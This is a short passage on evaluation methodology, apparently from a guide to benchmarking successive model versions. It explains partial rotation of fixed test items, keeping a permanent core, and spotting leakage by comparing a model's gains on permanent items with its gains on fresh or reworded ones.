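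Partial rotation is a better compromise for most panels. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh one, and the random part of the panel described earlier supplies the fresh items. If the evaluator also replaces a fifth of the fixed items at each release, oldest first, successive versions share 80 percent of them, but after five releases none of the original items remain. Keeping a permanent core, perhaps half of the fixed items, preserves the comparison with the reference version. The evaluator should run each new item on both the outgoing and incoming versions so that it has a baseline from the start.

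Comparing the two sets also helps detect leakage. If a new version gains 8 points on the permanent items and 2 points on fresh items of similar difficulty, the 6-point gap suggests leakage or tuning, unless noise could explain it. The evaluator can then replace the permanent items that show the largest unexplained gains, but should first run both model versions on reworded copies of those items. A model that has only memorized an answer is more likely to fail the reworded copy than one that has learned the skill.
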